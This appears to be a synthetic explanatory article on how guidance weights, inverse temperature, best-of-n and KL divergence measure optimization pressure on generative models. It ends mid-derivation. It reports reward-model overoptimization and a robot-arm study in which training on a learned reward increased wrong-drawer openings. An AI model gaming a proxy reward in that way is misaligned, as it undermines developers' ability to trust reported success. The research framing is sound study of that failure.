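# Guidance weight, inverse temperature and KL divergence as measures of optimization pressure

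## What would it mean to measure how hard a model is being optimized?

A generative model is a program that produces samples, such as images, passages of text or robot movements, from a probability distribution learned from data. Developers usually push the model toward outputs that score well on some objective. Guidance alters each step of an image generator so that the picture matches a prompt more closely. A lower temperature makes a model favour its best-rated outputs more strongly. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights until high-scoring outputs become common. Each method has its own setting (a guidance weight, an inverse temperature, a number of samples, a penalty coefficient), and these settings have no common unit. "Optimization pressure" is a loose name for how hard the model has been pushed.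 It is unclear whether the phrase refers to a single quantity, or whether any of the settings measures it.

The base distribution, p, is what the model samples from before optimization, and the optimized distribution, q, is what it samples from afterwards. The proxy objective is the score that the method optimizes, and the gold objective is the score that the developers actually care about. The two differ because gold scores are usually slow to collect. Asking people whether an answer is helpful takes time, so developers train a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings, and optimize its predictions instead. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which made both scores quick to compute. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, then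 optimized language models against the proxies. The gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. They call this overoptimization, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The gold score's eventual fall is the main reason to measure optimization pressure. If the fall always began at the same measured pressure, a developer could stop optimizing before that point without collecting any gold scores.

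### Yudkowsky's measure

One early proposal came from outside machine learning practice. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, wanted to quantify how strongly a mind, or a mindless process such as natural selection, steers the world toward what it prefers. He needed two ingredients: a preference ordering over outcomes, and a measure over the space of outcomes that describes what would happen with no optimizer at work. Take the outcome that actually occurred, add up the default probability of every outcome that ranks at least as high, and take the negative logarithm:

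power(x) = −log₂ P(the default process does at least as well as x)

In an earlier post, *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky gave the example of a one-in-a-million target, which takes about 20 bits to hit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) restated the definition with a smaller example. Getting the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes takes 2 bits of optimization power, because chance would do at least as well two times in eight.

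The definition measures the outcome of a search and ignores the work done to reach it. Readers objected to this at once. One commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if nobody counts evaluations, time or resources, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Yudkowsky suggested keeping the measure and dividing it by the resources used, a ratio he considered closer to intelligence. A later commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* reserved "power" for what an observer sees in the outcomes and used "effort", or "pressure", for how much work the search takes. The distinction matters here because the settings of a generative model mix the two. The n in best-of-n is the number of attempts, while a guidance weight has almost no connection with the amount of computation, since a sampler takes the same number of steps at weight 2 as at weight 10.

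A harder problem is defining the default, meaning what the world would have been like without a mind steering it toward the outcome. We need it to say how improbable the outcome would have been, but there may be no principled way to construct it. The default is unusually easy to get for generative models because the base distribution exists as a working program, and anyone with access to it can draw as many unoptimized samples as they like.

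### KL divergence

The literature on generative models mostly uses a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(q‖p) = the average of log( q(x) / p(x) ), over samples x from q

The KL divergence of the optimized model q from the base model p is the average, over outputs sampled from q, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under q than under p. It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q can produce an output that p never would. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

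KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares a fair coin with one that lands heads nine times in ten. If the fair coin is the base p and the biased coin is the optimized version q, KL(q‖p) is 0.37 nats. If the roles are swapped, it is 0.51 nats. Gao and colleagues, like most others who study reward models, average under the optimized distribution. The KL values below follow that convention unless noted otherwise.

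KL also grows with the square of the change when the change is small. Moving the fair coin to 60% heads gives a KL of 0.020 nats, and moving it to 70%, twice as far, gives 0.082, about four times as much. This is why Gao and colleagues plot their results against the square root of KL, which behaves more like a distance.

What does any of this have to do with optimization? The link is a short calculation that Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao included in a 2022 post for OpenAI. Suppose someone draws samples from the base model and keeps the first that falls in some target set, and suppose the base model lands in that set with probability a. Inside the set, the new distribution is the old one divided by a; outside, it is zero. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is therefore 1/a for every sample that can occur, and the average of its logarithm is exactly

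KL(q‖p) = −log a

Hitting a one-in-a-thousand target requires a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is just under 10 bits. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same amount to an outcome that just makes the best thousandth. Because the two measures agree here, Hilton and Gao used KL divergence to measure "how much optimization we have done".

The agreement holds only when the target consists of the best outcomes, which the definition of KL doesn't require. Suppose one person keeps only the most helpful thousandth of a chatbot's answers, and another keeps only answers whose character count leaves a particular remainder when divided by 1,000, which also happens about one time in a thousand. Both filters produce a KL of about 6.9 nats, but only the first makes the answers more helpful. KL is the same for both because its formula doesn't include the objective, whereas Yudkowsky's measure distinguishes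 them by using a preference ordering. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some changes to a model raise its KL without raising either the proxy or the gold score, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

An unoptimized model ought to score zero, but if there are no ties, Yudkowsky's measure gives it 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, when averaged over the model's whole distribution. This is because the fraction of base samples that do at least as well as a random base sample is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of −log of such a number is 1 nat. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a follow-up to MacDermott's post, observes that the only process that scores zero is one that always produces the worst outcome.

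Attempts to improve on both have had little success. A preference ordering ranks outcomes but doesn't show how much better one is than another, so MacDermott tried weighting outcomes by utility. He measured utility relative to the worst case and calculated what share of the utility expected by default comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This share depends on how bad the worst case is, so adding an imaginary catastrophe with probability zero drives the measured optimization toward zero. He also considered John Wentworth's proposal to convert a utility function into a probability distribution and count bits against that. The extra bits of one action over another then equal its extra utility, so doubling every utility doubles those bits even though it changes no preference.

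*Optimisation Measures* shows, more discouragingly, that six reasonable-looking conditions together force the measure to be expected utility with some choice of scale, which adds nothing to reporting the score. The conditions include that rescaling the utility function should make no difference, that unchanged expected utility should count as zero optimization, and that more expected utility should count as more optimization. Scott Garrabrant avoided this result by dropping one of the conditions, linearity under mixing, and defining the amount of optimization as the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would do at least as well. If KL divergence measures the disturbance, any divergence beyond that minimum is "wasted motion", and the character-count filter would count as zero optimization.

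Garrabrant's version averages under the default distribution, whereas KL divergence is usually averaged under the optimized one. In the usual direction, the distribution that reaches a given average score with the least divergence is the default distribution reweighted by the exponential of the objective, and an inverse temperature sets the strength of that reweighting. His idea is therefore closer to machine learning practice than it looks. However, it measures waste, meaning divergence beyond the minimum needed for that score, and it still requires someone to specify the objective.

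### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n is the one common method for which the KL follows from the dial by arithmetic. Give every possible output a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of base samples that score below it on the proxy. A base sample then has a rank spread evenly over that interval. The best of n samples has the largest of n such ranks, and the probability that the largest is below u is uⁿ, since all n must be. Its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, against a density of 1 for the base. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u for the winner is −1/n. Hence

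KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula appears in a footnote of *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 OpenAI paper on training summarizers, and became standard. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is strictly an upper bound, but it is close when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice. The table compares the formula with the average of Yudkowsky's measure, which for best-of-n is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n nats.

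| n | KL from the base (nats) | Average Yudkowsky power (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.08 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.74 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 11.6 |

For large n the two columns stay about 1.6 nats apart, so it makes little difference here which one a researcher plots. Both grow slowly. Doubling n adds less than 0.7 nats, and going from 6 nats to 10 takes sixty times as many samples. Hilton and Gao remark that best-of-n suits only small amounts of optimization for this reason; with reinforcement learning, in settings such as summarization, OpenAI had typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline.

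The columns agree only because the Yudkowsky column takes the proxy's own ranking as the preference ordering. Using a different ranking would change that column but not the KL column. If the proxy is unrelated to the gold objective, best-of-60,000 still has a KL divergence of 10 nats, but its average power under the gold ordering is 1 nat, the same as an untouched model's.

### How a diffusion model samples

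Guidance is used in diffusion models, which mostly generate images but also video, sound and robot actions. These models generate data by reversing a process that gradually turns training images into noise. Each step of that process shrinks the image's values slightly toward zero and adds a little random noise, until only noise remains. The noised images at each noise level have a probability distribution, and the network learns the gradient of the logarithm of its density, known as the score (unrelated to a reward model's score). At any point in the space of noisy images, the score points toward places where noised data are more common.

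To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and works down through the noise levels, following the arrows. It can do this in two ways. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) writes them as a pair of equations, with time t running backwards from noise to data:

stochastic: dx = ( f·x − g²·score ) dt + g·dW

deterministic: dx = ( f·x − ½·g²·score ) dt

Here f describes how the noising process shrinks the image at each moment, g describes how much noise it adds, and dW is fresh randomness. The stochastic sampler keeps adding noise, which scatters the samples, and it follows the score twice as strongly as the deterministic sampler to pull them back. The deterministic sampler adds no noise along the way, so its starting noise determines the final image. The standard stochastic and deterministic samplers are DDPM and DDIM, respectively.

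A theorem shows that the deterministic and stochastic samplers pass through the same distribution at every noise level, and so produce the same distribution of finished images. Their individual paths differ, however. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) plots them for a toy distribution with two humps, where the deterministic paths are smooth and never cross, while the stochastic ones are jagged. The theorem requires an exact score and starting noise from the right distribution, as *Posterior Flow Matching* (2026) states. Real samplers use a learned score and a finite number of steps. The injected noise then tends to shrink accumulated errors but worsen the error from taking large steps.

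Guidance changes the score vectors that the sampler follows. In its usual form, the network supplies one score for images in general and another for images that match the prompt, and the sampler follows the first plus γ times the difference between them. At γ = 0 the prompt has no influence, at γ = 1 the sampler uses the model's own conditional score, and above 1 it extrapolates beyond that score. Best-of-n acts on finished outputs, and their new probabilities can be derived in a line of algebra, but γ rescales a vector at every noise level during sampling, and no similarly short derivation gives the probability of the finished image.

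### Setting, shift and effect

Much of the confusion about optimization pressure comes from using the term for three different things. The first is the setting the operator chooses, which may be γ, n, an inverse temperature λ, or the coefficient of a penalty in reinforcement learning. The second is the shift, or how far the outputs moved from the base distribution, usually expressed as the realised KL. The third is the effect on the proxy and gold scores.

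In best-of-n sampling, n almost completely determines the KL, so the difference between the setting and the resulting shift is easy to miss. It is easier to see in reinforcement learning, where developers often add a penalty proportional to the KL to keep the model from moving too far. The penalty's coefficient does not determine the KL on its own, though it may look like a natural measure of pressure. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning with the coefficient at zero, and the KL kept growing, roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the shift depended on when they stopped. When they did vary the coefficient, the gold score tracked the realised KL rather than the coefficient, although they warn that this finding could be sensitive to other training choices.

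Two models can move about equally far from the same starting model and still behave differently. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model that controls a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In eight runs the reward came from Robometer, a learned model that scores success from camera images. In eight others it came from the simulator, which has a direct record of which drawer is open. By the end, the models had moved an average of 2.46 nats per decision from the starting model under Robometer and 2.33 under the simulator's reward. Success rose by 10.0 percentage points under Robometer and by 14.5 under the simulator's reward. The share of attempts in which the robot failed the task and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.2 points under Robometer and by 1.9 under the simulator's reward.

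The shifts are nearly equal partly because the training procedure aims for a fixed KL per update whatever the reward. With distance about constant, the difference in outcomes has to come from the direction of the movement. Within a single reward, the gain in success increased with KL. In a second set of Robometer runs, from a different starting model, the KL per decision rose from 0.46 to 1.01, 1.62 and 2.15 nats at successive checkpoints, and the gain in success rose from 1.1 to 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points.

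Comparing two KL values requires knowing what each one counts. Those figures are in nats per decision, and one attempt at the drawer contains many decisions, whereas the best-of-n values above are in nats per complete output. Those figures also cover the whole chain of denoising steps behind each decision, so they can overstate the divergence between the finished actions but not understate it.

### Four tests for a unit

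A unit is calibrated if equal values mean equal amounts of optimization. This definition is circular, because "amount of optimization" is what is in dispute. It becomes testable once we specify what has to stay the same, and there are four natural candidates.

1. **Models.** Push two different base models toward the same objective with the same method until the number reads the same. The effects should be the same too, up to differences in what the models could do to begin with.
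2. **Objectives.** Keep the model and the method, and change the objective. Three units spent on brightness in an image and three units spent on fidelity to a prompt should be comparable pushes.
3. **Methods.** Reach the same reading by guidance, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. If the number is a unit, it should not matter which method produced the reading. Hilton and Gao already had doubts on this score about KL, and warned in their post that "not all nats are equal".
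4. **The turn.** The gold objective should start to fall at a reading that one can predict beforehand, from other models or from small pilot runs.

Someone comparing checkpoints from a single training run needs none of these, only a number that goes up as training proceeds. A safety limit for every image generator on the market would need at least the first and the fourth.

The fourth test also depends on the choice of gold objective, and a poor choice can make it pass vacuously. In the drawer experiment, task success was still rising at the last checkpoint under both rewards, so using it as the gold objective would have shown no downturn. Yet under one of the rewards, the robot was opening the wrong drawer more and more often.

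## What do a guidance weight and an inverse temperature fix?

A guidance weight does not measure the amount of optimization, even if sampling is exact, so that a model produces precisely the distribution its setting specifies. Real guided samplers only approximate that distribution. Guidance, low temperature and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty all have target distributions of the same form. In that form, the setting determines how much the KL divergence increases with the next small gain in average reward. The total divergence also depends on how rewards vary across the base model's outputs.

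### The tilted distribution

Reinforcement learning with a reward r(x) and a KL penalty aims for the distribution q that maximises

average of r under q − β × KL(q‖p)

The coefficient β is the amount of average reward the developer will give up to avoid one nat of KL. If q can be any distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising something under a constraint. The constraint here is that the probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating with respect to the probability of a single output x and setting the result to zero gives

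r(x) − β·[ log( q(x)/p(x) ) + 1 ] + constant = 0

The constant is the same for every output, so rearranging leaves

q(x) = p(x) · exp( λ·r(x) ) / Z, where λ = 1/β

The tilted distribution multiplies each output's base probability by the exponential of λ times its reward, then divides by Z, the average of exp(λ·r) over base samples, so that the probabilities sum to 1. At λ = 0, it is the same as the base distribution. If one output has one more unit of reward than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 at λ = 1 and 7.4 at λ = 2. In physics, the same formula is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with energy in place of negative reward, which is why λ is called the inverse temperature.

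A zero derivative could in principle mark something other than the maximum. Substituting the formula back into the objective rules this out, because for any q the objective equals

β·log Z − β × KL(q‖tilted distribution)

The second term is zero when q is the tilted distribution and lowers the total otherwise, so the best achievable value is β·log Z. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) also derives this value from a more general result. The same rearrangement gives a second way to train. Ou, Si and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* that moving a diffusion model closer to the tilted target is the same task as raising its reward minus β times its KL.

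### Guidance as a tilt

Bayes' rule turns guidance into the same formula. For a prompt or class label c, the conditional distribution p(x|c) is proportional to p(x)·p(c|x), where p(c|x) is the probability that image x belongs with c. A model that follows its prompt in the ordinary way is thus already a tilt of the unconditional model, with reward log p(c|x) and λ = 1. Guidance raises the exponent:

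target(x) ∝ p(x) · p(c|x)^γ = p(x) · exp( γ·log p(c|x) )

So λ = γ. In the original method, classifier guidance, a separate network estimates p(c|x) for noisy images, and the sampler adds γ times the gradient of its logarithm to the score. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, found that they needed weights above 1. At a weight of 1, their classifier assigned the intended classes a probability of about 50%, but the images did not look like those classes. At larger weights the images did match the classes, and the classifier's probability rose close to 100%.

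Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. Their version is the usual one, which combines a conditional and an unconditional score, and it comes from applying Bayes' rule in reverse: p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x). Inserting that ratio gives

target(x) ∝ p(x)^(1−γ) · p(x|c)^γ

which is the same tilt with the same λ. The equivalence needs exact scores. Ho and Salimans note that the difference between two learned scores is generally not the gradient of any classifier's log probability, because nothing in the network's design forces it to be.

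Published guidance weights need care to compare because papers define them differently. Ho and Salimans use (1 + w) times the conditional score minus w times the unconditional score, so w = 0 gives the plain conditional model. In *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025), w = 0 gives the unconditional model and w = 1 the conditional one. *Diffusion Sampling Path Tells More* (2025) uses this second convention, as does *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), where the weight is written ω.

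| Source | Symbol | Value for the unconditional model | Value for the conditional model | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Salimans | w | −1 | 0 | 1 + w |
| *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* | w | 0 | 1 | w |
| *Diffusion Sampling Path Tells More* | w | 0 | 1 | w |
| Jin and colleagues | ω | 0 | 1 | ω |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, guiding an unconditional model | s | 0 | 1 | s |
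| Dhariwal and Nichol, guiding a conditional model | s | −1 | 0 | 1 + s |

The last two rows differ because they use different base models. The tilt strength is γ relative to the unconditional model and γ − 1 relative to the conditional model. The KL divergence also depends on the base. At γ = 1, it is zero from the conditional model and usually positive from the unconditional one.

Dhariwal and Nichol tested guidance with both unconditional and conditional models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They reported the Fréchet inception distance, which measures the statistical mismatch between generated and real images, so lower is better. At s = 1, the distance was 33.0 with the unconditional model and 4.6 with the conditional one. Part of that gap comes from the convention, since s = 1 means γ = 1 for the unconditional model and γ = 2 for the conditional one. But the conditional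 model without guidance also has γ = 1, and it scored 10.9. With exact sampling and a perfect classifier, the two γ = 1 runs would have had the same score.

### Temperature

Ho and Salimans presented guidance as a substitute for low temperature. Other image generators could trade variety for quality by shrinking their random inputs. The obvious equivalents in a diffusion model are scaling up the score or injecting less noise, but these gave blurry pictures.

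Sampling at temperature T means raising the base probabilities to the power 1/T and renormalising. Since p^(1/T) is p times p^(1/T − 1), this is also a tilt:

target(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( λ·log p(x) ), where λ = 1/T − 1

When the reward is the model's own log probability, T = 1 gives λ = 0, T = 1/2 gives λ = 1, and T = 2 gives λ = −1/2, which shifts probability towards unlikely outputs. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows that adding the base model's log probability to the reward has the same effect as changing the base model's temperature. It also combines temperature and the reward in a target with separate exponents for the base model and the reward, so describing that target takes two numbers.

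For language models, the formula applies only if x is a complete answer. The usual temperature setting works on one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this gives a different distribution. *Power-SMC* (2026) traces the difference to normalisation. Ordinary temperature sampling rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 at every token, while the true tilt rescales them once, over complete answers.

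*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a two-token example. The first token is a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. After a, the next token is a with probability 0.9; after b, the two tokens are equally likely. The four answers aa, ab, ba and bb therefore have probabilities 0.54, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.20. At T = 1/2, the true tilt squares these probabilities and renormalises them, so answers that start with b have a total probability of 0.213. Token-by-token sampling gives them 0.308, because it squares and renormalises the first-token probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, without accounting for what follows. The true tilt gives b less probability because every answer that starts with b is fairly improbable.

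The probabilities above also give a KL from the base of 0.13 nats for the true tilt and 0.064 nats for the token-by-token version, about half as much at the same nominal temperature.

To sample from the true tilt in steps, we must weight each partial output by the average of exp(λ·r) over the ways the base model might finish it. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule for both diffusion models and language models. In the example, λ = 1 and exp(r) is the answer's probability, which averages 0.492 after a and 0.20 after b. Multiplying these averages by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.295 and 0.08, so b gets 0.213 of the total, which is the correct share. For real answers, the average runs over an enormous number of continuations. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that methods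 for approximating this average miss the target at realistic computing budgets.

### The weight as a price

How much KL does a tilt of strength λ spend? Let R be the average reward under the tilted distribution. For every output, log(q/p) equals λ·r − log Z, and averaging over q gives

KL = λ·R − log Z

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, write this out for a model choosing from a finite list of answers. Differentiating it shows what happens as λ rises. The derivative of log Z is R, and the derivative of R is the variance of the reward under the tilted distribution. By the product rule, the derivative of KL is R + λ·Var(r) − R, so

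dKL/dλ = λ × Var(r)

dR/dλ = Var(r)

Dividing the first by the second cancels the variance:

dKL/dR = λ

This last equation shows that, at tilt strength λ, a small increase in average reward adds KL at a rate of λ nats per unit of reward. The weight fixes this rate but not the total KL. Similarly, two households that both use electricity until one more unit is no longer worth 30p to them may have very different bills.

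The price starts at zero and rises with λ, so the first gains in reward cost almost no KL and later ones cost progressively more. For small λ, the variance is still close to its value under the base model, and adding up the cost gives

KL ≈ λ² × Var(r) / 2

The variance in this formula depends on the base model, the reward and the prompt. The operator does not choose it and usually does not know it.

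The results above concern only the proxy objective, and the weight sets the trade-off between that objective and KL. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formula for any other property of the outputs: its average changes by its covariance with exp(λ·r) under the base model, divided by Z. For a weak tilt, this is about λ times the property's covariance with the reward. As with best-of-n, a weak tilt therefore barely raises the average gold score if that score is uncorrelated with the proxy among base samples.

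### One weight, two models

Suppose the same reward function scores the outputs of two base models, and each model's rewards are normally distributed with mean zero. The standard deviation σ is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second. Tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean by λσ² and leaves its spread unchanged, so the variance formula for the KL, λ²σ²/2, is exact at every λ.

| σ | λ | KL (nats) | Rise in average reward | Rise in standard deviations | Best-of-n with the same KL |
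|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | n ≈ 19 |
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 18 | 6 | n ≈ 180 million |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | n ≈ 19 |

At λ = 2, the marginal KL per unit of reward is the same for both models, but the second model's total KL is nine times the first's. In the best-of-n column, this is the difference between picking the best of 19 samples, which is routine, and picking the best of 180 million, which is impractical for most purposes. Reducing the second model's KL to 2 nats requires λ = 2/3.

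The tilt matches best-of-n only in KL. The best of 19 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.84 standard deviations above the mean on average, slightly less than the 2 that the tilt gains for the same KL. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* notes that tilted distributions give the highest average reward available at each level of KL.

The second and third rows also suggest dividing every reward by its standard deviation under the base, so that equal weights produce equal KL. This works for normally distributed rewards because their KL depends only on λσ. With rewards scaled this way, the average reward rises by the square root of twice the KL, a relation that appears again in the experiments on reward models. Many rewards are not normally distributed, however, and for them equal weights can still produce different KLs.

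### Yes/no rewards

Some tasks have only two outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a mathematical answer is right. Let the reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let a be the base model's success rate. The tilt multiplies the odds of success by exp(λ) without changing the relative probabilities of the successful outputs. As λ grows, the tilted distribution approaches the base distribution restricted to successes, and its KL divergence from the base distribution rises toward a limit of −log a, the same value as for filtering. This limit is 0.69 nats for a task the base model solves half the time and 4.6 nats for a task it solves one time in a hundred.

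| λ | Success rate and KL, from a base rate of 50% | Success rate and KL, from a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88%, 0.33 nats | 7%, 0.08 nats |
| 5 | 99%, 0.65 nats | 60%, 2.09 nats |
| 10 | almost 100%, 0.69 nats | 99.6%, 4.56 nats |
| no limit | 100%, 0.69 nats | 100%, 4.61 nats |

The two columns could describe two prompts given to one model under one reward. At λ = 2 the KL on the easier prompt is about four times that on the harder one, but at λ = 10 the KL on the harder prompt is more than six times that on the easier one. Which prompt's answers have moved further therefore depends on the weight, and the average KL reported for a training run doesn't show the difference between prompts.

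Dividing the reward by its standard deviation σ does not make the KL equal across prompts either. A prompt with a 50% success rate has σ = 0.5, and one with a 1% success rate has σ of about 0.1, so λσ is close to 1 for the first at λ = 2 and for the second at λ = 10. The KL is 0.33 nats for the first prompt and 4.56 nats for the second. For a normally distributed reward with λσ = 1, it would be 0.5 nats.

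Guidance has the same ceiling when each image's class is certain. If p(c|x) is 1 for images of the class and 0 for all others, raising it to any positive power changes nothing, so an exact sampler produces the same distribution of images at γ = 10 as at γ = 1. With 1,000 equally common classes, the KL from the unconditional model would be 6.9 nats at both weights. With an exact sampler, weights above 1 have an effect only because p(c|x) varies among the images that could belong to the class.

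The ceiling applies to the tilted distribution, but not to every model that always succeeds. A model that repeats one correct answer also earns the full reward, but its KL is minus the logarithm of that answer's base probability, which can be far above the ceiling. With β = 0, the objective scores both solutions equally. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that without the KL penalty the objective doesn't refer to the base model at all, so training can destroy abilities the model already had.

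### The scale of the reward

If every reward is multiplied by 10, λ must be divided by 10 to give the same tilted distribution. The scale of the reward is arbitrary for most reward models. Madhow and colleagues use this freedom to divide the reward by the penalty coefficient, which lets them set the coefficient to 1 throughout their analysis. Two laboratories that both train at β = 0.1 therefore apply the same effective penalty only if their rewards share a scale.

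Adding a constant to every score, by contrast, has no effect, because it multiplies every output's weight by the same factor and dividing by Z cancels that factor. The constant can differ between prompts, so a prompt's KL divergence depends only on the spread of scores among its answers, not on whether those scores are all high or all low.

A guidance weight looks easier to interpret, since its reward is a log probability and has a natural unit. Both the reward and the KL are in nats, so γ is a pure number. At γ = 3, each extra nat of log p(c|x) adds three nats of KL at the margin. But the spread of the reward still depends on the prompt. A prompt that separates the base model's images sharply has a wider range of log p(c|x) than a vague one, and the same γ will usually produce a larger KL for it.

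### Mixing a base model with a fine-tuned one

The tilted form has a practical use. Suppose a developer has trained a model q with penalty coefficient β, and that training reached the optimum. Then log(q/p) equals r/β minus a constant, so the ratio of the two models' probabilities contains the reward. Raising that ratio to a power k gives

p(x) · ( q(x)/p(x) )^k ∝ p(x) · exp( k·r(x)/β )

which is the tilted distribution for a coefficient of β/k. The developer can thus imitate training at many different penalties while having trained only once. At k = 0 the mixture is the base model, at k = 1 it is the fine-tuned model, and above 1 it extrapolates. This is the classifier-free guidance formula with the fine-tuned model in place of the conditional one.

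Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) built a sampler on this idea in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. At each token, it adds k times the fine-tuned model's logits (its raw scores for each possible token) to (1 − k) times the base model's. Because it normalises at every token, it only approximates the mixture of complete answers, just as ordinary temperature only approximates the tilt. To find out how much the approximation matters, they also retrained models at the corresponding penalties and compared the results.

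In a first test, the reward depended only on whether a summary's length fell between 40 and 50. Mixed and retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar spreads of lengths, while the quality of the summaries declined as the length reward rose. The second test used summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model trained on human preferences. Starting from one model trained at β = 0.1, Liu and colleagues varied k from 0.5 to 10, which corresponds to coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. When a larger language model compared summaries for 1,000 posts, the results for mixed and retrained models mostly agreed, even for k above 1. Some of those larger values of k gave better results than the original model, so the penalty at β = 0.1 had been too strong.

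When the task was to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything, k = 2 reduced the invented content, but at k = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. One would expect copying from a strong tilt toward a reward that penalizes additions. The stray characters could come from the reward model, imperfect fine-tuning or the token-by-token approximation, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. The method also doubles the time and memory needed for sampling, so later work tries to get the same control from a single model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a model to reproduce the mixture, and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) tries to avoid both retraining and distillation.

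Jin and colleagues extended the idea to diffusion models by mixing scores, a method they call reinforcement learning guidance. They checked the β/k relation on a one-dimensional toy distribution with two humps and a reward proportional to position, and the samples closely followed the predicted curves. They then applied the method to full-sized image generators. One model, fine-tuned to render text legibly, was 54% accurate at k = 0, 89% at k = 1 and 93% at k = 2.8, while its visual appeal score fell from 5.40 to 5.20 to 5.00.

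Jin and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned to produce images that compress poorly, and measured a compression ratio of 1.35 at k = 1, 1.43 at k = 1.6 and 1.37 at k = 3. Under an exact tilt, the average reward cannot fall as λ rises, because its derivative with respect to λ is the variance of the reward. If the ratio is a fair stand-in for the reward, the sampler at k = 3 was no longer producing the distribution that β/k describes. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation assumes fine-tuning has converged to the tilted optimum. They add that GRPO, the training method behind the text-rendering model, has an optimum of a different form, so for that model k is a useful control but does not correspond to a known change in β.

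Even when the theory holds, k is only a multiple of the tilt that fine-tuning applied. At k = 1 the mixture has the same KL as the fine-tuned model, which may be 0.5 nats or 50. How the KL grows beyond k = 1 depends on the reward. With normally distributed rewards it grows as k², so a KL of 2 nats at k = 1 would become 8 at k = 2 and 200 at k = 10. With the length reward at β = 0.1, the exact tilt at k = 1 already multiplies the odds of an acceptable length by about 22,000. Unless acceptable lengths were extremely rare to begin with, few failures remain, and raising k to 10 would add almost no KL.

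## Does guided sampling produce the distribution that the weight names?

Guided sampling does not, in general, produce the tilted distribution with λ = γ. It would if the sampler followed that distribution's score at every noise level, but the guidance formula gives a different score. Better networks and finer steps do not remove this discrepancy.

The guided score is γ times the conditional score plus (1 − γ) times the unconditional one. At each noise level, this is exactly the score of the product p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ), with both densities taken at that level. This product comes from adding noise first and then tilting, but a sampler that is to end at the tilted distribution needs the score that comes from tilting first and then adding noise. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) point out in *What does guidance do?* that the two operations do not commute. Apart from special cases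 such as γ = 0 and γ = 1, the two orders agree only when no noise is left, and by then the image is nearly finished.

### A case with an exact answer

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) gives an example that can be solved completely. The "image" is a single number x, normally distributed with mean 0. Its variance is 2 without a prompt and 1 with the prompt. Let γ = 3.

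The exponent of a normal density is −x² divided by twice the variance, so raising the density to a power multiplies the reciprocal of its variance by that power, and multiplying densities adds their reciprocals. The tilt's reciprocal variance is therefore 3 × 1 − 2 × ½ = 2, and its variance is 0.5.

For the noising process, take the version called variance-exploding, which adds noise without shrinking the image. Once the noise has variance t, the unconditional variance is 2 + t and the conditional variance is 1 + t. The guided score is then −a(t)·x, where

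a(t) = 3/(1+t) − 2/(2+t)

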